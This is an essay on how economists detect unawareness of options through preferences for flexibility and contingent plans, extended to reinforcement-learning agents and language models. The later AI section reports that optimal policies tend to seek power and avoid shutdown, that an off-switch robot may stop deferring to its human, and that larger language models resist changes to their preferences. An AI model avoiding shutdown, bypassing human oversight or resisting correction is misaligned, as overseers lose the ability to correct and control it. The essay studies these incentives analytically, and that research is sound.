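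The last result establishes less than introspective unawareness, which requires that the agent actually be unaware of something. In the example, the shop might sell only x and y. Hal would then be aware of every phone there is without knowing it, and he would still refuse every plan. Piermont acknowledges this. A refusal is therefore evidence that the agent suspects he is unaware of something, and he may be mistaken.

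A person can also suspect that there are options he hasn't thought of and still accept a contingent plan. If Hal thinks there are probably other phones but is sure he won't hear of them in the next six months, he gains nothing by waiting, so he will accept a plan that covers x and y.

### Putting a price on the refusal

An observer who wants to know whether Hal would refuse every plan can't offer him all of them one by one. Piermont instead has the agent propose a plan and state the payment she would need to commit to it. Call this payment her commitment price. The rest is a procedure that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964:

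1. Hal reports a plan and a commitment price.
2. The observer draws a random payment from a known distribution.
3. If the payment is at least as high as Hal's price, he receives it and Avril carries out the plan. If it is lower, he receives nothing and chooses for himself in six months.

Suppose that, net of price, the better of x and y will be worth $200 to Hal and the other $100. Each is equally likely to be the better one, depending on prices. The plan "whichever is the better buy at the posted prices" is worth $200 to him, and the plan "x" is worth $150. He also sees a 30% chance of hearing about a phone worth $100 more than the better of the two. Waiting is then worth 200 + 0.3 × 100 = $230, so his true price is $30 for the first plan and $80 for "x".

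His report decides only whether he commits, and has no effect on how much he receives if he does. If he asks for $50 and the draw is $40, he has to wait, though $40 would have more than made up for the $30 he loses by committing. If he asks for $10 and the draw is $20, he commits and ends up $10 worse off than if he had waited. When every payment from $0 to $100 is equally likely, his average gain over simply waiting is:

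| Plan reported | Price reported | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Better buy of x and y | $30 (true) | $24.50 |
| Better buy of x and y | $10 | $22.50 |
| Better buy of x and y | $50 | $22.50 |
| Phone x | $80 (true) | $2.00 |

Hal does best by reporting his best plan and the true price for it. If he were certain he had heard of every phone, waiting would be worth only $200, and he would report a price of zero. A positive price for his best plan is the evidence of unawareness. The 30% is only an illustration, since Piermont doesn't assume that agents can put a probability on discovering something.

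### Why the agent supplies the list

Hal names the phones and writes the conditions himself, so the observer's questions can't alert him to phone z. Piermont's procedure doesn't require the observer to know which phones exist, so the observer can detect Hal's suspicion about things that neither of them has thought of.

Mentioning a single new option can also change how much the agent thinks she is missing. In another of Piermont's examples, Avril wants to hire Hal for the summer to write a program. The best programming language depends on which of two states occurs. Hal knows C++, which suits state 1, and Java, which is the better of the two in state 2. He could instead develop his own app, which he expects to be worth 3 to him in state 1 and 4 in state 2. Avril can offer him a contract that specifies C++ in state 1 and Java in state 2, with a small payment that makes the contract worth as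 much to him as the app. She would get 4 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, an average of 3.

Haskell, a language Hal hasn't heard of, would be better for both of them in state 2, giving Hal 5 and Avril 4. But if Avril mentions it, Hal will realise how little he knows about programming and raise his estimate of what he could do on his own to 6 in state 1 and 5 in state 2. Avril would then have to pay him 3 in state 1 to hire him, leaving her with 1 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, an average of 2.5. So she doesn't mention Haskell.

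Avril can do better still with an incomplete contract that specifies C++ in state 1 and leaves state 2 for later. If state 2 occurs, she tells Hal about Haskell and he accepts, so she gets 4 in both states. Piermont notes that an incomplete offer might make Hal suspicious, and leaves this to future work. An observer who drew up Hal's list of options would face a similar difficulty, because a longer list could raise Hal's commitment price even if it contained a better plan.

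### Would Kreps's diner accept a plan?

In an appendix, Piermont relates the test to subjective states. One menu *dominates* another if the agent knows today that, whatever she learns, she will then know of an item on the first menu that is at least as good as everything on the second. Every ranking of menus that satisfies Kreps's conditions agrees with the domination relation of some agent who is aware of everything and reasons perfectly. For such an agent, a finite menu is undominated exactly when it consists of the items in some acceptable plan.

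The diner waiting for a medical test result would therefore accept a plan. "Steak after a good result, chicken after a bad one" gives her the same 2.5 as the restaurant that serves both, so she would pay nothing extra to choose on the night, but Hal would, even with a plan available.

Hal is close to the example Dekel and colleagues wanted. His behaviour is sensible, but an agent in their model wouldn't act this way, because her largest menu already contains everything she could choose. He doesn't violate any of their axioms, which apply only to menus of items the agent knows. Instead, as they had suggested, the assumption that the agent knows all the items fails.

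But the test detects people who suspect that they are missing options, and someone can know all his options without having foreseen everything. The investor who has never thought of a revolution in Haiti knows that he can buy an umbrella, save or invest. He can write the plan "invest if I then know that investing is best; otherwise buy the umbrella in the rain and save if it is dry". The plan is worth 8.25 to him, as much as keeping every option open, so he accepts it and the test misses his unawareness. Piermont's logic allows such conditions because its language includes statements about the agent's own preferences. With them, he can cover a revolution without thinking of one, just as the literal reading of subjective states replaces events with payoffs.

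Someone must judge whether the condition in a plan like this is true. If the investor judges it himself, committing to the plan is the same as choosing later from the three actions he knows today. The test then compares two rights to choose later. An observer could run it without conditions or Avril by asking Hal how much more he would pay for the right to choose in six months from everything then in the shop than for the right to choose from the phones he can list today.

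### Events that the agent has not foreseen

Asen Kochov's *A behavioral definition of unforeseen contingencies* (2018) studies unforeseen events instead of missing options, and it addresses the problem of ambiguity more directly. It separates unforeseen events from ambiguous ones by considering choices over time. The agent in the paper is aware that her foresight is limited.

An earlier paper, *A Model of Limited Foresight* (Kochov, 2009), illustrates the idea with two investments. The agent is risk-neutral and doesn't mind when she is paid. Investment R pays $10 in period 2 if a certain event happens in period 1, and $10 in period 3 if it doesn't. Investment L also pays a total of $10 in every state, but the payments depend on events further in the future.

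Suppose she values R at $10 and L at only $8. If she foresaw all the events and knew what L paid in each, she would see that its total was always $10. Her beliefs about the events and any aversion to ambiguity would make no difference, because the total doesn't depend on the odds. Kochov concludes that she foresees the event behind R but not all of those behind L. A choice in which all the uncertainty resolves in one period can't reveal this, because any investment certain to pay $10 would then pay $10 in every state, and anyone can value that.

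An investment is *effectively certain* if its stream of payments is equally good in every state. The agent foresees a set of events if she values every effectively certain investment that depends only on those events at what it is sure to deliver. The formal definition covers every such investment, not just R, because she could value R correctly by coincidence.

Her valuation of L also changes over time. If she understands everything by period 1, she will then value L at $10 whatever has happened, yet today she would sell it for $9 and regret the sale in every case. Kochov proves that an agent must foresee everything if her plans are consistent over time, depend only on what can still happen, and value outcomes the same way in every state. Kreps had conjectured that behaviour over time might reveal which events a person foresees.

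Piermont objects that this is misinterpretation rather than unawareness, because the things the agent supposedly hasn't thought of are already part of the investments she ranks. That also means the observer must know every event and what L pays in each, so he can't detect a gap in foresight that he shares. A low value for L could also come from poor arithmetic, since the agent may know every event but not notice that the payments always add up to $10. Her correct valuation of R is some evidence against this, but only if L is no more complicated than R.

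The distinction between unawareness and ambiguity also depends on how ambiguity is defined. *Ambiguity and awareness* argues that information is ambiguous if it is open to several interpretations, and that concepts from the study of unawareness can model this. On that view, some ambiguity is a form of unawareness. Kochov's distinction concerns a narrower kind of ambiguity, in which the agent knows the states but not their probabilities.

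### Plans that leave room for discoveries

A plan for many periods usually rests on an event tree, which lists everything that might happen next at each point, so the planner can choose an action for every branch. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2017) extends this framework to agents whose awareness grows and who know that it may. The model builds on Vierø's work with the economist Edi Karni, in which an act can have an outcome labelled as something the agent is unaware of. The agent can be interpreted as having a belief about how likely she is to discover such a thing, like Hal's 30%.

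An agent like this can plan for a discovery but can't say in advance what she will choose once she makes it. Hal can at best write an open clause, such as "if I hear of a new phone, let me choose". Piermont's definition excludes such clauses because a plan has to name an item in every case. If the observer allowed them, Hal would accept a plan, since the clause lets him delay his choice in the case where he wants to. The observer could then measure Hal's suspicion by the amount he would pay for the clause, which is $30 in the example.

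Piermont points out that the models of Karni and Vierø require the analyst to know in advance what the agent is aware of, and make strong assumptions about how she values unknown outcomes. In return, the models can predict not just that she will pay something for delay, but how much, and how the amount changes as she learns.

### Other reasons to refuse a plan

Piermont proves that no fully aware agent refuses every plan. But unlike real people, the agents in the model write plans without effort or expense, trust whoever carries them out, and reason perfectly about everything they are aware of.

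Suppose Hal is certain that he has heard of every phone, but prices could take 20 combinations. Working out the best phone for one combination in advance takes effort he values at $1, while choosing on the day, with the prices in front of him, takes none. With the same random payments as before, a complete plan earns him $50 on average, less $20 for the effort, or $30. A plan with only three conditions might be $10 worse than waiting. If he reports that plan with a price of $10, he gains $40.50 on average, less $3 for the effort, or $37.50. He does better with the short plan, so the observer sees a positive price even though Hal doesn't suspect that there are phones he hasn't heard of. A rule such as "the better buy at the posted prices" avoids the problem, but not every plan can be stated so briefly.

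Hal may also doubt that Avril will follow his instructions. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that she will buy the wrong phone, and that this would cost him $100, he will ask for $10 to commit. Piermont raises a related difficulty, which also applied to the publisher with the dull manuscript. An agent who is aware of everything may still prefer delay, because nobody can enforce a plan that depends on something she can't prove. A computer could carry out a plan that depends on posted prices, but no outsider can carry out one that depends on how a phone feels in Hal's hand. Hal may also want to choose for himself, even if someone else would reliably carry out his plan.

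Another problem is that some people choose well once they are in a situation but badly when they must reason about several hypothetical situations in advance, which economists call a failure of contingent thinking. Hal may know every phone and every possible price and still expect his plan to contain a mistake. Piermont's model excludes such people by definition. Implicit knowledge is what someone would know if she were fully aware and drew every logical conclusion, so the model attributes any difference between implicit and explicit knowledge to unawareness.

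The observer could remove much of this by running the procedure twice, once for an ordinary shop and once for a shop that Hal knows will sell only x and y, with the same uncertainty about prices. The effort of writing a plan, distrust, a taste for choosing and poor contingent thinking should affect both commitment prices about equally. If Hal asks for $42 in the ordinary shop and $12 in the other, the $30 difference is a reasonable estimate of how much of his price is due to the shop's open range of goods. That $30 would still include ordinary uncertainty if he had heard rumours of a particular new phone, though he could then have put the phone in his plan.

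### Plans that the agent is wrong to accept

A naively unaware Hal reports a plan for x and y and a price of zero, and so does a Hal who really has heard of every phone. A low commitment price is therefore no evidence of good foresight. The naive Hal will lose by committing if a better phone comes out.

We can identify the naive agent later, when he wants to change his plan. *Sequential Trading with Coarse Contingencies* (Auster, Kettering and Kochov, 2021) models an economy of such agents. In its example, an agent foresees an event in which he expects an income of 11, but he hasn't distinguished the two equally likely cases within it, with incomes of 10 and 12. He and the others make complete plans today. When they become aware of new risks, markets reopen and they buy insurance.

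Auster and colleagues prove that agents still consume exactly what they would have consumed if they had foreseen everything, provided that they learn of each risk before it materialises and can insure against it, their expectations are right on average, and the unforeseen risks affect how total income is divided but not how large it is. An observer who looked only at consumption would conclude that the agents had foreseen everything, and only the new round of trading shows that they had not.

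If the unforeseen risks affect total income, the agents save too little or spread the cost of insurance badly, and some may default because they can't renew their debts at the prices they expected. These agents would have accepted a contingent plan without asking for any payment. The observer has to return after their awareness has grown and ask whether they still want to carry out the plan to find out that they had overlooked something.

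## Testing artificial agents for unforeseen contingencies

According to *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014), the more unaware a decision maker is of states that matter, the more flexibility she prefers. Research on artificial agents suggests that an observer would often be wrong to infer the reverse, that a computer program expects the unforeseen because it keeps its options open. An agent with one known objective may move towards a larger set of outcomes because the best one happens to be there, and an agent that is unsure which of two objectives it serves may strictly prefer a larger menu, though neither has overlooked anything.

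### An agent with one known objective

In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, a *reward function* specifies an agent's objective by giving a number to each state it can be in. Suppose a robot stands at a fork. If it turns left, it ends up in room A. If it turns right, it can go on to room B or room C. It then stays in that room for good. If the rooms are worth 1, 0.3 and 0 in some order, there are six possible reward functions:

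| Room A | Room B | Room C | Best turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | Left |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | Left |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 | Right |
| 0 | 0.3 | 1 | Right |

Turning right is best in four of the six cases, although in each case the robot knows exactly what it wants.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this result for Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. Under the paper's definition, most reward functions favour the right turn if, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour right as favour left. The proof pairs the rearrangements. If left is best, room A has the highest value, and swapping the values of A and B makes right best. Each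 rearrangement that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, and the rearrangements in which C is the best room put right ahead.

The same reasoning applies to shutdown, which leaves an agent in one state forever when it could usually have reached many others by continuing to run. Turner and colleagues conclude that policies maximizing average reward tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it best not to run straight into a ghost, though few of them resemble the game's own score. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments, and trained programs rarely reach the optimum. The count also treats all rearrangements alike, while designers try to choose a good reward function, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge.

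These agents have no strict preference for flexibility. Suppose room B is worth 1, room C 0.3 and room A nothing. The robot turns right, but it values the menu {B, C} at 1, the same as {B} alone, so it would give up nothing to keep room C open. Turning right shows only that the best room is on the right, because the choice at the fork is between {B, C} and {A}.

Turner and colleagues also define the *power* of a state as roughly the reward that an optimal agent could collect from there, averaged over a range of reward functions. If the value of each room is an independent random number between 0 and 1, one available room is worth ½ on average and a choice of two is worth ⅔. This average has the same form as the additive representation of Dekel and colleagues, with reward functions as the subjective states. But the uncertainty here is the analyst's, and the theorems hold even if he knows the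 reward function. If he took the difference of ⅙ as the amount of reward the robot would give up for a second room, he would be attributing his own uncertainty to the robot.

Optimal agents also do not always go where power is highest. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a state with power ¾ and another to a state with power ⅔, but the first action is optimal with probability only ⅓ and the second with probability ⅔. This can happen if the first state offers one extra outcome but a longer route to the others, because the agent then takes the direct route unless the extra outcome is the best.

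### An agent unsure of its objective

Now suppose the robot works for one of two owners, with equal probability, and doesn't know which. The first values room B at 1 and room C at 0.3, and the second values room B at 0.3 and room C at 1.

| Menu | Known objective (first owner) | Unsure, will find out before choosing | Unsure, won't find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| {B} | 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| {C} | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
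| {B, C} | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |

If the robot will find out who the owner is before it chooses, it would give up any amount less than 0.35 to keep both rooms open. This is a strict preference for flexibility, but the robot can list both owners and what each wants. It would accept the contingent plan "B for the first owner, C for the second", which is worth 1, so the contingent-plan test would not classify it as an agent that suspects gaps in its foresight.

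The last column illustrates a point from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). An agent that can't learn anything more about its reward function can replace the possible reward functions with their average and behave exactly as before. Like the investor who expects no news from Haiti, it has no reason to want flexibility.

In their game, a robot can learn from whether a human switches it off. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it. Waiting keeps a menu of the other two options open, although the human chooses between them.

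Suppose a household robot is considering throwing out the papers on a desk. It believes this is worth 10 to the owner with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 2 = 4, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot waits, an owner who knows what she wants will allow the action only when it is good for her, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than acting at once or doing nothing, and is strictly better if the robot gives positive probability both to the action being good for the human and to its being bad.

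The robot faces no unforeseen contingencies here, since it knows both possible values of U and their probabilities. Its preference also depends on how well the owner chooses. If she makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 5 = 4.4, so the robot still waits. If she is wrong 30% of the time, waiting is worth only 3.6, so the robot acts at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler who is its only passenger. If the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

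*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) summarizes Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' result that a robot has less incentive to let a human switch it off if it is too certain of what she wants and knows she is irrational. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the setting to many states, with an agent that either acts on its own or asks for oversight. Its incentive to ask comes instead from the rewards it learns, and it doesn't have to be uncertain about what the human wants. An agent that leaves a decision open may therefore be doing only what its training rewarded.

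### Agents that know they may be missing something

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) studies an agent that doesn't know all the actions it could take. The agent realises that there may be others, and it can take a special action, *explore*, that may reveal a new one. The model specifies how likely each attempt is to succeed.

In their simplest example, the agent knows one action and also knows that exactly one better action exists, but not what it is. If earlier attempts have failed, the *t*-th attempt reveals it with probability 1/(t+1)², which is ¼ for the first attempt and 1/9 for the second. The chance that the first *t* attempts all fail is (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)), which is always above ½, so the agent is more likely than not to miss the better action however long it explores.

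More generally, suppose the agent has one action left to find and no attempt is certain to succeed. If the chances of success on each attempt add up to a finite number, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal play. If the sum is infinite, the algorithm of Halpern and colleagues learns to play near-optimally, though it may take a long time. With a constant 5% chance per attempt, for example, the agent has less than a 1% chance of missing the action after 90 attempts.

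This agent will give up reward to explore even if it already knows what every action on its list does. That is much closer to the evidence Kreps was looking for than ordinary exploration, in which an agent tries actions it knows about to find out what reward they give. The observer hardly needs the evidence, though, because he can read the chances of discovery from the algorithm's inputs. Such agents could still be useful for checking a test, by applying it to two programs that differ only in whether they allow for unknown actions and seeing whether the results differ.

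Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, give an agent other ways to find out that something is missing. The agent starts out unaware of some actions and of some variables that describe its situation. An expert who knows the whole problem occasionally tells it that another action would have been better, and that action may be new to the agent. If the expert recommends different actions in two situations that look identical to the agent, the agent infers that they differ in some way it doesn't know about and asks how. It also asks for help if no function of the variables it knows can explain the rewards it has received.

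Innes and Lascarides prove that if the expert never makes mistakes, the agent's losses eventually fall to a level the expert tolerates. In one experiment, a robot that has to fetch coffee starts out knowing only how to move and whether its owner has coffee. It discovers how to buy and deliver the coffee, but a tolerant expert never tells it about an umbrella that would improve its results only slightly. In a larger problem with 774,144 combinations of state and action, the agent also performed almost optimally.

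An earlier paper, *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018), explains why an ordinary learning agent can't make such discoveries. In the traditional approach, the agent can't discover a possibility outside its initial set of hypotheses, whatever evidence it sees.

The coffee robot's questions show that it has recognised a gap, but it recognises each gap only when something goes wrong. Before that, its algorithm gives it no reason to sacrifice anything to keep its options open, and it would probably accept a plan written in terms of the variables it knows. An observer who looked only for a preference for flexibility would miss the robot's unawareness, as he would miss that of the diner who overlooked salad.

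### How consistently language models choose

An observer can't read a list of known actions from a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from a large body of human writing. The observer has to rely on the model's choices, which researchers have begun to collect.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders. Larger models were more consistent, and in the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle (preferring x to y, y to z and z to x). The more capable models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average value of its outcomes, as Dekel and colleagues require of later tastes. The rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the two models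 checked in detail, remained highly correlated across seven languages, different phrasings and option labels, and when the question followed long extracts of software code.

These were stated preferences, since the models never received what they chose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and then perform them. They also found fewer cycles in more capable models. But several models strongly favoured options in certain positions, and Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues in which models' choices were only moderately coherent. So the evidence that capable models rank pairs of options consistently is fairly good but not unanimous.

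The position bias matters most when a model has little reason to prefer either option. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), an option's position alone never determined the choice when one investment was better in every respect (0 of 1,260 comparisons). It did in 14% of choices between higher return and lower risk, and in 42% of choices between investments that the fitted model rated equally good. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o picked whichever option came first when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but always took $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. They interpret the habit as a way of expressing indifference.

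If they are right, an observer can recover the indifference by averaging over both orders. Any study of menus would need this step, because the important question is often whether an agent is indifferent between {steak} and {steak, salad} or strictly prefers the longer menu. If the observer always listed the longer menu first, a model that favours the first option would appear to prefer flexibility.

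Among these studies, an experiment by Mazeika and colleagues on two-step processes comes closest to testing choices between menus. One starting state might lead to a good outcome with probability 70%, and another with probability 20%. Larger models tended to value the starting states according to their likely outcomes. But chance determined the final outcome, whereas an agent with a menu chooses it. None of the studies has a model choose a menu now and an item from it later, and a search for studies of this kind found none.

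### Carrying the two tests over

We can therefore only infer how the sharper tests would work on language models. An observer could start by adapting the method of Wang and colleagues. A model would choose today between a contract to summarize a report, a contract to translate it, and a contract that allows either. Later it would see the report, choose a task if its contract allowed, and carry it out. To find out whether the model strictly prefers the third contract, the observer must make it give something up for the extra option. Wang and colleagues found that models tend to choose shorter versions of tedious tasks, so the observer might require it to sort a list of names. This would work only for models that avoid such tasks.

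The frequency comparison, which checks whether an agent values the options it later uses, is much easier to run on a model than on a person because the observer can repeat the later choice in hundreds of separate conversations. Wang and colleagues spent only about $800 running all 20 models. An option that a model picks 1% of the time has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 conversations, but less than a 1% chance of never appearing in 500. A model that starts each conversation with no memory of the others also can't learn from its earlier picks, which greatly weakens the main objection to Ahn and Sarver's test.

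But frequencies are harder to interpret. A language model usually samples its answer from a probability distribution, so if it translates in 20% of conversations, this may be noise rather than evidence that it overlooked a reason to translate. The observer could check by varying the report. If the model nearly always translates reports in French and summarizes the rest, its choices depend on the report's language, which it could have anticipated. If the proportions are the same for every report, the case for an overlooked contingency is weak.

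Long menus may make the noise worse. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) compares eight models on legal multiple-choice questions, and all of them changed their choices more often on questions with 32 options than on those with four. For the two versions of the Jev model, the rate of changed choices rose from about 21% to around 70%. The two groups contained different questions, so the extra options may not be the only cause. Still, an observer who offered a model a long menu could mistake instability for a wide range of tastes.

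It is also unclear whether choices made in separate conversations come from the same agent. The copy of the model that picks a task may have no information about the contract that another copy chose. If the observer shows it the earlier choice, it may pick the extra option merely to be consistent. The observer could run the test with and without showing the earlier choice and see whether the frequencies differ.

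In the contingent-plan test, the model would write its own plan and name its commitment price, once for an open set of options and once for a set it knows to be complete. As with Hal, a question about options it hasn't thought of may prompt it to consider them. The observer can measure how much the question changes the model's plans by asking some copies and not others. He can't do this with a person, because he can't undo the question's effect and can compare that person only with somebody else.

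The same method can test for particular gaps. A model may have learned about phone z in training but leave it out when planning a phone purchase. If copies that see the remark "there might or might not be a phone called z" write better plans than copies that don't, the second group had probably overlooked z in Dekel and colleagues' sense. This would not show that they suspected a gap.

A model's acceptance of a plan may also be weak evidence that it expects no surprises. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on selection problems with a "none of the above" option. No model chose it when a solution existed. When none did, three models chose it only 56% to 61% of the time, and the fourth, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, chose it 3% of the time. A model that is reluctant to reject everything on a list may also be reluctant to reject every plan. The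 paper also found that when the information given didn't settle what someone preferred, the answer format (free response or a list of options) significantly affected models' answers in about half of the comparisons. An observer should therefore ask for commitment prices in more than one format.

A model may also want to restrict its later choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were less willing to accept futures in which their preferences had reversed. Such a model might choose a binding plan to prevent a later copy with different preferences from deciding, even if it also suspects that it has missed something. Its desire to commit could then hide its desire for flexibility, as with the gambler who was tempted by Haiti.

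The opposite error is at least as likely. Human writing is full of advice to keep one's options open and prepare for the unexpected, and a language model can repeat that advice whether or not it expects anything in particular. If it explains a refusal by saying that unforeseen circumstances may arise, the explanation adds little evidence beyond the refusal. The refusal may come from the same habit, so the observer should describe the contracts neutrally, without words such as "flexible" or "locked in". He should also include a case in which extra options are useless, for example by telling the model that its list is complete and that it will learn nothing more before it picks. If it still sorts just as many names to keep the extra options, its choices are no evidence that it expects something it can't foresee.
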